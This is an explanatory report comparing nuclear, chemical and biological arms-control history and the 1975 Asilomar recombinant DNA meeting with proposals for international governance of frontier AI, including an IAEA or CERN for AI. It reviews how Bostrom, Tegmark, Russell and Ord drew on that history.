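# Nuclear and biotechnology precedents for governing AI, from the early AI risk books to the IAEA-for-AI and CERN-for-AI proposals

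## What are Asilomar, Pugwash, the IAEA, CERN and the weapons treaties?

Since the Second World War, scientists and governments have tried several times to limit dangerous technologies. States have signed treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and have set up international organisations to check compliance with some of them. In 1974 biologists paused some of their own experiments until they could agree on safety rules. People who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite these episodes, along with the European physics laboratory CERN, when they argue for international control of the most advanced AI systems. The comparison is often prompted by the question of whether people have ever deliberately held back a powerful technology.

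Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, doubts that anyone can hold AI back. In his book *The Coming Wave*, quoted in the essay *Efficacy of AI Activism*, he writes that for general-purpose technologies "proliferation is the default", and that high economic rewards, rising nationalism and the open release of AI software all encourage it. Matthijs Maas is more hopeful in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), a survey of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. States gave up most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, known at the time as "death dust".

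It is harder to say how many of these cases were deliberate in the sense that matters for AI. Some projects ended because officials thought them too expensive or unworkable, and others because of bureaucratic infighting. Maas attributes only a few to real concern about risk, to treaty commitments or to public pressure. The list may also be too short, since weapons that nobody built leave few records. The research group AI Impacts has looked for clearer cases, in which somebody had a strong incentive to go ahead but hesitated or declined. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on studies of geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment.

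Suleyman and Maas disagree less than they seem to. Suleyman's claim is about technologies with uses throughout the economy, whereas most of the abandoned projects in Maas's survey were weapons or large state programmes. Maas also concedes that AI lacks much of what made restraint easier in the past, such as a long development period without profitable products, or a single institution controlling the work.

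### Norms, treaties, inspectorates and a laboratory

The precedents that recur in the AI debate differ in kind. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that the members of a group enforce on one another, mainly through reputation. A treaty legally binds the states that join it. An inspectorate is a standing organisation whose staff check whether states are keeping their promises. A laboratory does research and doesn't have to restrain anyone.

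The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs come closest to the first kind. They grew out of a manifesto of July 1955, in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned of the danger of nuclear weapons and called on scientists to meet and assess it. Twenty-two scientists met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. According to ISYP's *What is Pugwash?*, a history by the movement's student and youth branch, the scientists included Americans and Soviets, and later conferences kept up unofficial contact between the two sides through the Cold War. Pugwash has no formal membership and makes no rules, and people attend in a personal capacity. Any influence it has comes from what participants tell their governments afterwards. British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* credits its working groups with contributing to several treaties, including two of those below.

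Asilomar is a conference centre in California, and its name has become shorthand for a February 1975 meeting there on recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that researchers have spliced together from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues had published a letter asking scientists to suspend certain experiments of this kind until an international conference could consider the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that about 150 scientists from several countries attended, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists concluded, though not unanimously, that the work should go on under strict guidelines. Congress passed no law on the matter, but the US National Institutes of Health, which funded the vast majority of the projects, issued such guidelines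 in 1976 and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them.

The scientists at Asilomar concentrated on laboratory safety. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) points out that they left biological warfare off the agenda. States were dealing with it separately through the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect a month after the Asilomar meeting. The BWC is an example of arms control, meaning agreements between states that limit the making, holding, testing or use of weapons. Its parties, which number 188 according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025), promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The BWC has no provision for verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. One reason is that a biological weapons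 programme is hard to identify.

States did accept inspection for chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans the whole class of weapons and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the OPCW's force at about 100 international civil servants.

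States can also verify a treaty without an organisation of this sort. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement lasted thirteen years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that in agreements between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time, whereas agreements among many states used an institution's inspectors in almost half of cases. A hundred governments would struggle to manage mutual visits, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politics.

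The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the central agreement on nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It has 191 member states, more than any other arms control treaty except the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the non-profit NTI. Five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to help others acquire the bomb, and the other members promise not to make or acquire one. In return, those other members receive access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the five to pursue disarmament.

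The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that the non-nuclear states keep their side of the NPT bargain. The agency is eleven years older than the treaty. President Eisenhower proposed it to the United Nations in December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, and the IAEA's *History* describes the result as a dual mission, to promote nuclear technology and to control it. The agency exercises that control through safeguards, a system of accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that tests whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the NPT, when it came into force, obliged its non-nuclear members to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and used nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras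 and more than 24,000 seals, across 191 states, according to its own figures in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The whole agency, including the staff who promote nuclear medicine and power, has about 2,500 employees, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*.

Unlike the other precedents, CERN was founded to build something. Twelve European states signed its convention in 1953, and it was established near Geneva the following year. CERN's *Where did it all begin?* gives two motives, to stop European physicists leaving for America and to help unite the continent after the war. Its core facilities are particle accelerators, the machines physicists use to study the smallest constituents of matter, and member states pay for them jointly. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for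 Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each state one vote in the council, sets contributions mainly by national income, rules out military work and requires the organisation to make its results generally available. CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members today. The United States is an observer, and China has only a cooperation agreement.

| Precedent | Start | Who took part | What it restrained or built | Kind |
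|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash | 1957 | Scientists, as individuals | Unofficial talks on nuclear and other weapons | Forum that can spread norms |
| Asilomar | 1975 | Mostly molecular biologists | Risky recombinant DNA experiments | Norm, later a funding condition |
| BWC | In force 1975 | 188 states | Biological weapons | Treaty without an inspectorate |
| CWC and OPCW | In force 1997 | States | Chemical weapons | Treaty with its own inspectorate |
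| NPT | In force 1970 | 191 states | Spread of nuclear weapons | Treaty that relies on the IAEA |
| IAEA | 1957 | States | Diversion of nuclear material; also promotes peaceful uses | Inspectorate and technical agency |
| CERN | 1954 | 12 European states, now 25 members | Shared accelerators for basic physics | Laboratory |

### Frontier AI, compute and model weights

This report compares these precedents with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and help plan an experiment, though its developer didn't build it for any of these tasks in particular. Some developers aim to build superintelligence, AI that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Much of the argument for international control concerns that prospect more than present systems.

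A developer makes such a model by training it. Large numbers of specialised chips, in one or more data centres, process enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored as a computer file. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

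Compute means the chips and processing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Rules for frontier AI commonly define which models they cover with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, the rule would apply to a company once one of its training runs passed a hundred trillion trillion operations, regardless of what the model could do.

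AI is also dual use, meaning that the same technology can serve peaceful and harmful purposes. Nuclear technology and biology are too. An enrichment plant, for example, can produce both reactor fuel and material for a bomb. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that dual use is a worse problem for AI than for chemical weapons. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it has found a violation. An inspector who finds a cluster of AI chips still has to judge whether someone is using it dangerously, because the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

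### Three uses of an analogy

Writers on AI put these precedents to three different uses, and a mismatch that ruins one of them may leave the others standing.

A precedent can prove that restraint is possible. One good counterexample disproves the claim that no one has ever held back a powerful technology, and it need not resemble AI closely. The biologists' moratorium of 1974 is enough, as is a government's decision to abandon a nuclear weapons programme. This argument is hard to refute because it requires only that restraint has happened before, which is almost no evidence of how likely it is with AI. Maas, who assembled one of the longer lists of cases, denies that this history is a blueprint for policy.

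Using a precedent as a template for an institution is much more demanding, because the resemblance has to hold in whatever respects made the original work. An "IAEA for AI" would be an international body that sets standards for advanced AI and inspects compliance. A "CERN for AI" would be a publicly funded laboratory, shared by several states, for AI research or for building AI models. CERN's duty to make its results available suits particle physics, but it would be a poor fit for a laboratory whose results included the weights of a dangerous model. A designer can also borrow selectively. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would base the institution on the OPCW and its monitoring on the network of stations that detects nuclear tests, and they would not give the job to the IAEA. They still expect difficulties. By their figures, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a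 senior engineer in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspection rules would also need constant revision, because AI changes much faster than chemical weapons do.

This history also contains warnings. As early as March 1946, a board of American consultants cautioned that inspection would not be an adequate safeguard if national governments otherwise remained free to exploit atomic energy as they liked. The missile treaty that put inspectors at Votkinsk collapsed in 2019 after each side had accused the other of violations, and Mayhew and colleagues report that the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia has since expired without a replacement. The IAEA is also under strain. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke of rising attacks on nuclear facilities and eroding safeguards, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores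 commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026). The NPT has wide membership, but its review conference of May 2026 still broke down over Iran. Goodman (2026) notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also ended in deadlock over a single regional dispute.

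## What did Tegmark, Russell and Ord take from nuclear and biological history?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought the risks of advanced AI to general readers. All four authors took examples from nuclear weapons or large scientific projects, and Tegmark, Russell and Ord also drew on biology. Some of their examples hold up much better than others.

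Bostrom, a philosopher, asks whether several countries might build superintelligence jointly instead of racing each other. His precedents for large scientific collaborations are the International Space Station, the Human Genome Project and CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The partners in those projects mainly wanted to share the cost, and Bostrom expects a project with large consequences for national security to be harder to set up. A country that thought it could succeed alone would be tempted to try, and a country that joined might fear that its partners were using the results in secret programmes. His example is the Reykjavik summit of 1986, where Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev doubted the offer because the United States wouldn't share even milking machines.

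Bostrom still favours collaboration, because he thinks a joint project would spread the benefits more widely and ease the pressure that a race puts on every competitor to skimp on safety. He also discusses the failed American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. So he had considered something close to a CERN for AI, and the main objection to it, almost a decade before such proposals became common.

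### Tegmark's chemists and biologists

Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI and other technologies. His main historical argument comes from a July 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. He wrote the letter with Russell and reprints it in *Life 3.0*. They warned that an arms race would make such weapons as common as the Kalashnikov rifle, because unlike nuclear weapons they need no rare or costly raw materials. They compared AI researchers to chemists and biologists, most of whom do not want to build weapons and have supported the treaties that ban them. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and over 17,000 other people signed the letter.

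The letter appealed partly to self-interest, since a public that associated AI with killing might turn against the whole field. Tegmark goes further in his commentary, writing that people now know biology and chemistry mainly for medicines and materials because biologists and chemists once took a stand. He offers little evidence for this strong causal claim. The chemical industry, at least, had other motives. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who worked on both weapons treaties, says in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that companies took a very different view in the 1920s. They came to oppose chemical weapons after Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* had given chemistry a bad name, when doing so looked like good publicity.

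Tegmark acknowledges that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to write. Negotiators would have to decide whether to ban development, production or ownership, and whether to exempt defensive systems such as anti-aircraft guns. Enforcement would also be difficult, because a drone that delivers parcels differs little from one that delivers bombs. He responds that the bans on biological and chemical weapons were worth having despite significant cheating, because they stigmatised the weapons and so limited their use. The open letter had described the same bans as successful without mentioning the cheating. The claim in his commentary is easier to defend but weaker, since stigma may keep a weapon rare without ensuring that nobody is building one in secret.

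At a dinner in 2016, Tegmark asked Henry Kissinger, who had been President Nixon's national security adviser, about his part in bringing about the biological weapons ban. Kissinger replied that he had persuaded Nixon that a ban would be good for American security, because the United States was already a superpower thanks to its conventional and nuclear forces and had more to lose than to gain from a worldwide race in biological weapons. Russell joined them after dinner, and they discussed autonomous weapons. Tegmark thinks exactly the same argument applies to these weapons, since small rogue states and terrorists would gain most from an arms race by buying the weapons on the black market once somebody else had developed them.

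If Kissinger was right, a powerful state can have selfish reasons to give up a weapon, so campaigners don't have to rely on moral appeals. That would be a valuable precedent, so his account is worth checking.

### Why did Nixon give up biological weapons?

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and support a British proposal for an international ban, which became the BWC. Meselson, who was informally advising Kissinger at the time, confirms much of what Kissinger told Tegmark. In *Kissinger*, an email exchange with the historian Niall Ferguson, Meselson (2010) wrote that Kissinger shared "a good part of the credit". Kissinger had run the government's review and made every department argue for and against each option, regardless of its own preference, which kept the choice open for the president. He then recommended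 renunciation. Meselson added that, as far as he knew, Kissinger had never spoken about this on the record. The conversation in *Life 3.0* is therefore an unusual source, though it took place 47 years after the event.

Kissinger remembered an argument that Meselson had been making since 1963. Meselson spent that summer at the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in Washington and visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre in Maryland. In the Statecraft interview, which he gave at 94, he recalls asking his guide why the army made anthrax there. The guide said it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason to stop, because a country that can afford the most expensive weapons has no interest in introducing a cheap substitute that anyone could buy.

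Meselson planned his campaign methodically. Only the president could end the programme, so he set out to influence the president's advisers. In the Future of Life Institute's *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019), he describes how an editor at the *Washington Post* gave him the names of about thirty science journalists, and how he studied the subject until he could out-argue the weapons developers in public. He knew Kissinger from a Harvard lunch room and a Pugwash meeting in Europe, and wrote him short papers that made the case for and against every option.

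For several years the campaign achieved nothing visible. Thousands of scientists signed a petition that Meselson organised in 1966, but President Johnson never answered it publicly. The mood changed after March 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an army test of nerve agent in Utah. Television reports followed in early 1969, and Meselson testified at Senate hearings on 30 April. That day the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, wrote to Kissinger asking for a review. So Kissinger didn't start the process he later described, and the press and Congress were already paying attention when it began. The British draft treaty and news of an accident with an American chemical weapon on Okinawa followed in July. Jonathan Tucker's history *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) stresses both the television coverage and the scientists on the president's advisory committee. At the decisive meeting on 18 November,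 Nixon said the public relations aspect was very important.

The armed forces put up little resistance to ending the biological weapons programme. Meselson says in the Future of Life Institute interview that the air force couldn't calculate how many planes it would need to kill a given number of people, and that the army worried about infecting its own soldiers. The office responsible for these weapons rarely had anyone above the rank of colonel. He may overstate the case a little, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the programme so that the United States could answer a Soviet attack in kind. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, spoke up for it at the November meeting, but nobody there supported him and he didn't press the point.

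Meselson's influence is clearest in a second decision a few months later. Nixon's announcement had left open what to do about toxins, poisons that living things produce but that chemists may also be able to synthesise. Kissinger's paper for the president offered three choices: renounce all toxins, renounce only those made by living organisms, or keep them all. According to the Statecraft interview, Kissinger favoured the second option, probably to avoid a quarrel with Laird. Meselson had written a paper arguing for complete renunciation, and Nixon chose that. Kissinger later told Meselson that the paper's section on the president's authority and credibility had settled the matter. In that section, Meselson quoted a newspaper editorial's question about how the president could renounce one horror and embrace botulism.

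These are memories of events decades earlier, and the details vary. In one interview the other horror in the editorial is typhoid, and in the other it is nerve gas. According to Meselson's 2010 email, Kissinger also recommended renouncing toxins completely "in the end", which fits the later account only if Kissinger changed his mind. The main outline is still fairly secure, since it doesn't depend on who said what at Key Biscayne, the Florida resort where Nixon made the toxin decision. Nixon gave up a weapon that most of his advisers considered useless to a country with nuclear weapons, at a time when keeping it had become embarrassing.

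This makes the precedent narrower than *Life 3.0* suggests. Autonomous weapons may well become cheap, as Tegmark expects, so the worry about terrorists also applies to them, but armed forces want these weapons. Tegmark explains that a drone which needs no human controller will react faster in a dogfight, and he reports that the Pentagon requested $12 billion to $15 billion for AI-related projects in its 2017 budget. Frontier AI fits the precedent even less well, because it is expensive to build and the leading states expect to gain more from it than anyone else. In the 2019 interview, Tegmark asked Meselson what people who want to restrict AI weapons could learn from the biological ban. Meselson first said that the United States hadn't needed biological weapons. He said that treaties on war between robots might be much more difficult, though he hadn't thought about the question enough to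 have an opinion.

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute borrowed more directly from the biologists in January 2017, when it held a conference on AI at Asilomar, where they had met. According to an editorial reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, people debating AI, autonomous weapons, geoengineering and gene editing had already held up Asilomar as a model, and the geoengineers had also met there. The AI conference had a broader guest list than the biologists' meeting. One participant, in comments the institute published, was struck by the number of economists and ethicists among the technologists. The conference led to the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of commitments that researchers could sign.

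### Russell on chain reactions, reactors and embryos

Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and many of the people he hopes to persuade are his colleagues. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) praises *Human Compatible* for concentrating on present and near-future systems and turning to stranger scenarios only when it has to. Russell also uses history to persuade his colleagues, mainly by answering the claims AI researchers make to dismiss the risk.

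Russell answers the claim that superintelligence is impossible or very far away with a story about Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day. In a speech on 11 September 1933, Rutherford said that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. The next morning the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times*, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a reaction set off by one neutron releases more neutrons. Russell writes that the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours. Human Journey's *Human Compatible*, a short notice of Russell's book, quotes his conclusion that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy".

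"Essentially solved" is generous, because Szilard didn't yet know of an element that would sustain such a reaction. Physicists learned only in the winter of 1938–39 that uranium atoms could be split, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after the walk. The story shows that an expert's confidence that something can't be done is weak evidence that it can't. It is a poor guide to how quickly breakthroughs usually follow such predictions, since people rarely tell stories about the sceptics who turned out to be right.

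Russell also uses nuclear power to answer people who accuse him of being against technology. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of his book, he asks whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". He argues that neglecting the risks can destroy the benefits. The nuclear industry's growth slowed sharply after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and from 1991 to 2010 it added about a tenth as much net capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl. The psychologist Steven Pinker had written that the safety culture of advanced societies would take care of serious risks from AI. Russell objects that the same culture produced Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that a safety culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail.

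Chernobyl doesn't explain the whole decline, since cost and weak demand also held nuclear power back in many countries. But Russell's argument requires only that one company's accident can damage a whole industry. In a later essay, *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), he expects AI developers to have an economic interest in strict standards early on, because a failure would hurt them all.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell answers the objection that nobody can control research by pointing out that biologists have done so. At Asilomar they accepted limits on recombinant DNA work, and for decades they refrained from altering the human germline, meaning the DNA in eggs, sperm and embryos that children inherit. The germline norm is in one respect the better example for AI, because it ruled out an entire line of work, including work that some parents might have paid for, whereas Asilomar was mostly about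 laboratory safety.

That norm has since come under strain. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. More recently, according to the newsletter *Human Possibilities*, three professional organisations called for a ten-year hold on heritable genome editing, and researchers edited embryos anyway. The newsletter concludes that a moratorium binds only those already inclined to be careful.

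This verdict on the germline norm seems too harsh. The norm held for decades, and Russell only needed one that mostly works, because he set out to refute the claim that research can't be controlled at all. Whether such a norm would be good enough for AI depends on how much harm a single violation could do. He Jiankui's experiment affected a handful of children, while Russell himself argues that one badly designed superintelligent system could be a catastrophe for everyone.

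Russell recognises the difficulty. His main proposal, in the book and since, is technical. He wants developers to replace machines that pursue a fixed objective with machines that are uncertain what people want, and so ask permission and allow people to switch them off. In *If We Succeed* he puts governance second, arguing that policymakers can't write sensible rules until researchers agree on what a safe design looks like. He is less hopeful about enforcement, because somebody who wanted to take over the world might remove the safety features. He compares this to malware, which nobody has managed to eliminate. If institutions could solve the malware problem, he suggests, they might find a way to regulate AI that is less drastic than the ban on intelligent machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune*.

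In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), Russell said that most leading AI researchers had signed the open letter against autonomous weapons, and that he and others had presented their case at the White House and the United Nations. But after years of trying, he and his colleagues had failed to get the main professional association for AI to take a position, even though its charter commits it to promoting beneficial uses of AI. The diplomats meeting in Geneva worked by consensus, so a few opponents could block progress, and he listed the United States, Russia, Britain, Israel, South Korea and Australia among the countries opposed to a treaty. This complicates the analogy with biologists and chemists, because AI researchers had taken a stand without changing the positions of these governments.

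### Ord on small budgets and lucky escapes

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, writes in *The Precipice* about every kind of threat to humanity's long-term future, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He puts the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in a thousand from nuclear war. Yet his most detailed recommendations concern nuclear and biological weapons, fields that already had institutions to improve.

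Ord's best-known comparison is between the budgets of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and a McDonald's restaurant. When he wrote, the convention had four employees and an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of the average McDonald's. He proposed raising the budget to about $80 million, roughly what states spend on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and giving the BWC power to investigate suspected violations. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) still described the convention's resources as "meager" and made strengthening it one of two immediate priorities.

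The McDonald's comparison can mislead. The BWC's budget is small mainly because it has no inspectors, and more money wouldn't by itself give anyone the right to enter a laboratory. Ord's second proposal, the power to investigate, matters more than the first and would be much harder to get. The lesson for AI is that nearly every country can join a treaty that has almost no staff to implement it.

Ord also collects cases in which nuclear weapons nearly went off by mistake. Tegmark tells two of them at length in *Why Banning Killer AI Is Easier Said Than Done*, an excerpt from *Life 3.0*. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain decided to fire, but the launch needed the consent of three officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.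 In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would attack with so few and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had registered on a satellite as rocket flames.

Tegmark takes these stories as a reason to keep humans in control of weapons, and wonders what would have happened if an AI system that followed protocol had replaced Petrov. Ord is more interested in how much depended on luck. The near misses are evidence that governments did not always have the danger under control, even though decades passed without a nuclear war. Arms control treaties may have reduced the danger a good deal, but people who cite them as a success can't infer by how much from the absence of a war alone.

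Ord also uses the atomic bomb as an early case of scientists weighing a risk to everyone. In 1942 physicists on the American bomb project asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They correctly calculated that it wouldn't, but only a small group knew of the question, and nobody outside the project could check the answer. Experts in this field also made mistakes. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb overlooked a reaction in its fuel, and the test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, exploded with about two and a half times the expected force.

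Ord returned to this history in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The bomb project is a useful case because several attempts at restraint came before any treaty. Szilard assigned his chain-reaction patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Early in 1939, after the discovery of fission, he asked physicists in several countries not to publish work that might help Germany build a bomb, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American and British scientists began to withhold results in 1940, once the war had made the danger obvious.

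Fear of a German bomb then drove the American project, although Germany had given up large-scale work on one by 1942. When it became clear in late 1944 that the Germans had no bomb, Joseph Rotblat left the project. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. The others carried on, and the United States used the bomb against Japan less than seven years after the discovery of fission. This history is discouraging for anyone who hopes that scientists will stop when the reason for a race disappears. By then the project no longer needed the German threat to keep going, and officials and generals decided how to use the bomb.

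### Scientists, states or new institutions?

All four authors think people should start preparing long before superintelligence arrives. Russell compares this to detecting a large asteroid that will hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because nobody could know in advance how long it would take. They also agree that competition makes restraint harder, and each uses history to argue that the outcome isn't fixed.

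They disagree more about who should impose restraint. Tegmark starts with researchers, whose public stand is meant to push governments towards a treaty. Russell also starts with researchers, but he mainly wants them to agree on a safer way to build AI. By 2020 he was also wondering whether public opinion and the UN General Assembly might achieve what the talks in Geneva had not. Bostrom thinks mainly about states and their reasons to distrust one another. Ord puts the most faith in institutions. He recommends more capacity for the IAEA and a senior official in each major power responsible for existential risks. He also suggests that governments explore new international bodies and consider making it a crime to expose humanity to a risk of extinction. He is much less specific about AI, asking governments to explore options for international governance and to work together on safety.

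The evidence somewhat favours Ord and Bostrom on this point. Sundaram, who asks whether governance has to come from the top, notes that the familiar story of scientists raising the alarm after the Manhattan Project comes largely from scientists. Meselson's campaign is the best example of scientists' influence, but even he needed a scandal, a sympathetic official and a weapon the armed forces could do without. None of the arguments described here draws on Pugwash, although Rotblat helped to found it and Kissinger attended at least one of its meetings. The four books offer little on who would inspect an AI developer or what the inspectors would look for.

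## Can scientists restrain a technology by agreeing among themselves?

The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 is the best evidence that scientists can restrain themselves. Biologists paused promising experiments before anyone had been harmed or any government had told them to, and as far as anyone knows, they all complied. People have since tried something similar for AI at least three times, with much less success.

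### How the biologists stopped and started again

The worry began in 1971 with an experiment planned in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. According to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history in the Science History Institute's magazine *Distillations*, the laboratory meant to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and warned that the bacteria might carry cancer-causing DNA into people. Berg was indignant, but he backed away from that part of the work.

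Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much simpler way to splice DNA, which many laboratories could use. Scientists began calling Berg to ask for materials, and when he questioned them he found that some hadn't thought about the dangers at all. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

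In July 1974 the committee published its letter in three leading journals at once. The signatories asked colleagues everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance their species lacked, and not to join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains that they asked only for caution with ordinary animal DNA. The signatories included some of the people with most to lose from a pause, among them Boyer, Cohen and David Baltimore, who set aside his own polio studies with the new technique.

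When more than 140 scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar the following February, they couldn't agree on how dangerous the work was. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the letter but now wanted the pause to end with or without guidelines. The deadlock lasted until the final evening, when several lawyers spoke and, Berg recalled, "put the fear of God into the audience". One of them explained that scientists and their institutions might be liable if the research injured anybody.

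He and the other organisers wrote their recommendations that night. According to Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), they had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected no consensus. The participants insisted on voting, and all but a few, including Watson and Cohen, supported the document.

*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sets out the two principles behind the recommendations. Scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organisers sorted experiments into four levels. Putting frog genes into a bacterium needed modest precautions, while putting cancer-causing genes into a human virus needed much stricter ones. Some barriers were physical, such as special laboratories, and others were biological, such as strains of *E. coli* so weakened that they shouldn't survive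 outside the laboratory. A few experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being.

This scheme helped people agree on what to do even when they disagreed about the danger. They needed only a rough ranking of experiments and a promise to revise it, not a shared estimate of the overall risk. According to *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms*, the organisers admitted that the first estimates would be intuitive and expected them to improve as knowledge grew.

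The National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted interim rules based on the Asilomar statement almost immediately and published full guidelines on 23 June 1976. Some politicians wanted stricter controls. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build and then imposed its own three-month moratorium. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Berg, who had started the pause, travelled the country for much of this period, arguing against such controls.

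The fears faded because experiments continued without apparent harm. In early 1978 Berg counted more than 250 studies using recombinant DNA, with no sign of harm to people or the environment. Kennedy gave up his bill, and the NIH loosened its guidelines that year. In January 1980 the NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Grace writes that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on this research.

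### Why did they keep to it?

Grace wrote her case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI wanted to know whether the familiar story about Asilomar was true and whether it held lessons for AI. Grace interviewed Berg and Baltimore, among others, and found that informal pressure was the main reason scientists complied with the moratorium. Nobody enforced it, yet even scientists who thought it silly observed it.

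The pause was easier to agree on because the field was small. Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that only a handful of laboratories in the world could do the experiments under discussion. The signatories were the leading molecular biologists, whose good opinion a younger scientist would want to keep. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach now that science is more competitive and commercial. The pause also lasted only about seven months, covered only particular experiments, and came with a promise of a meeting to decide what should happen next.

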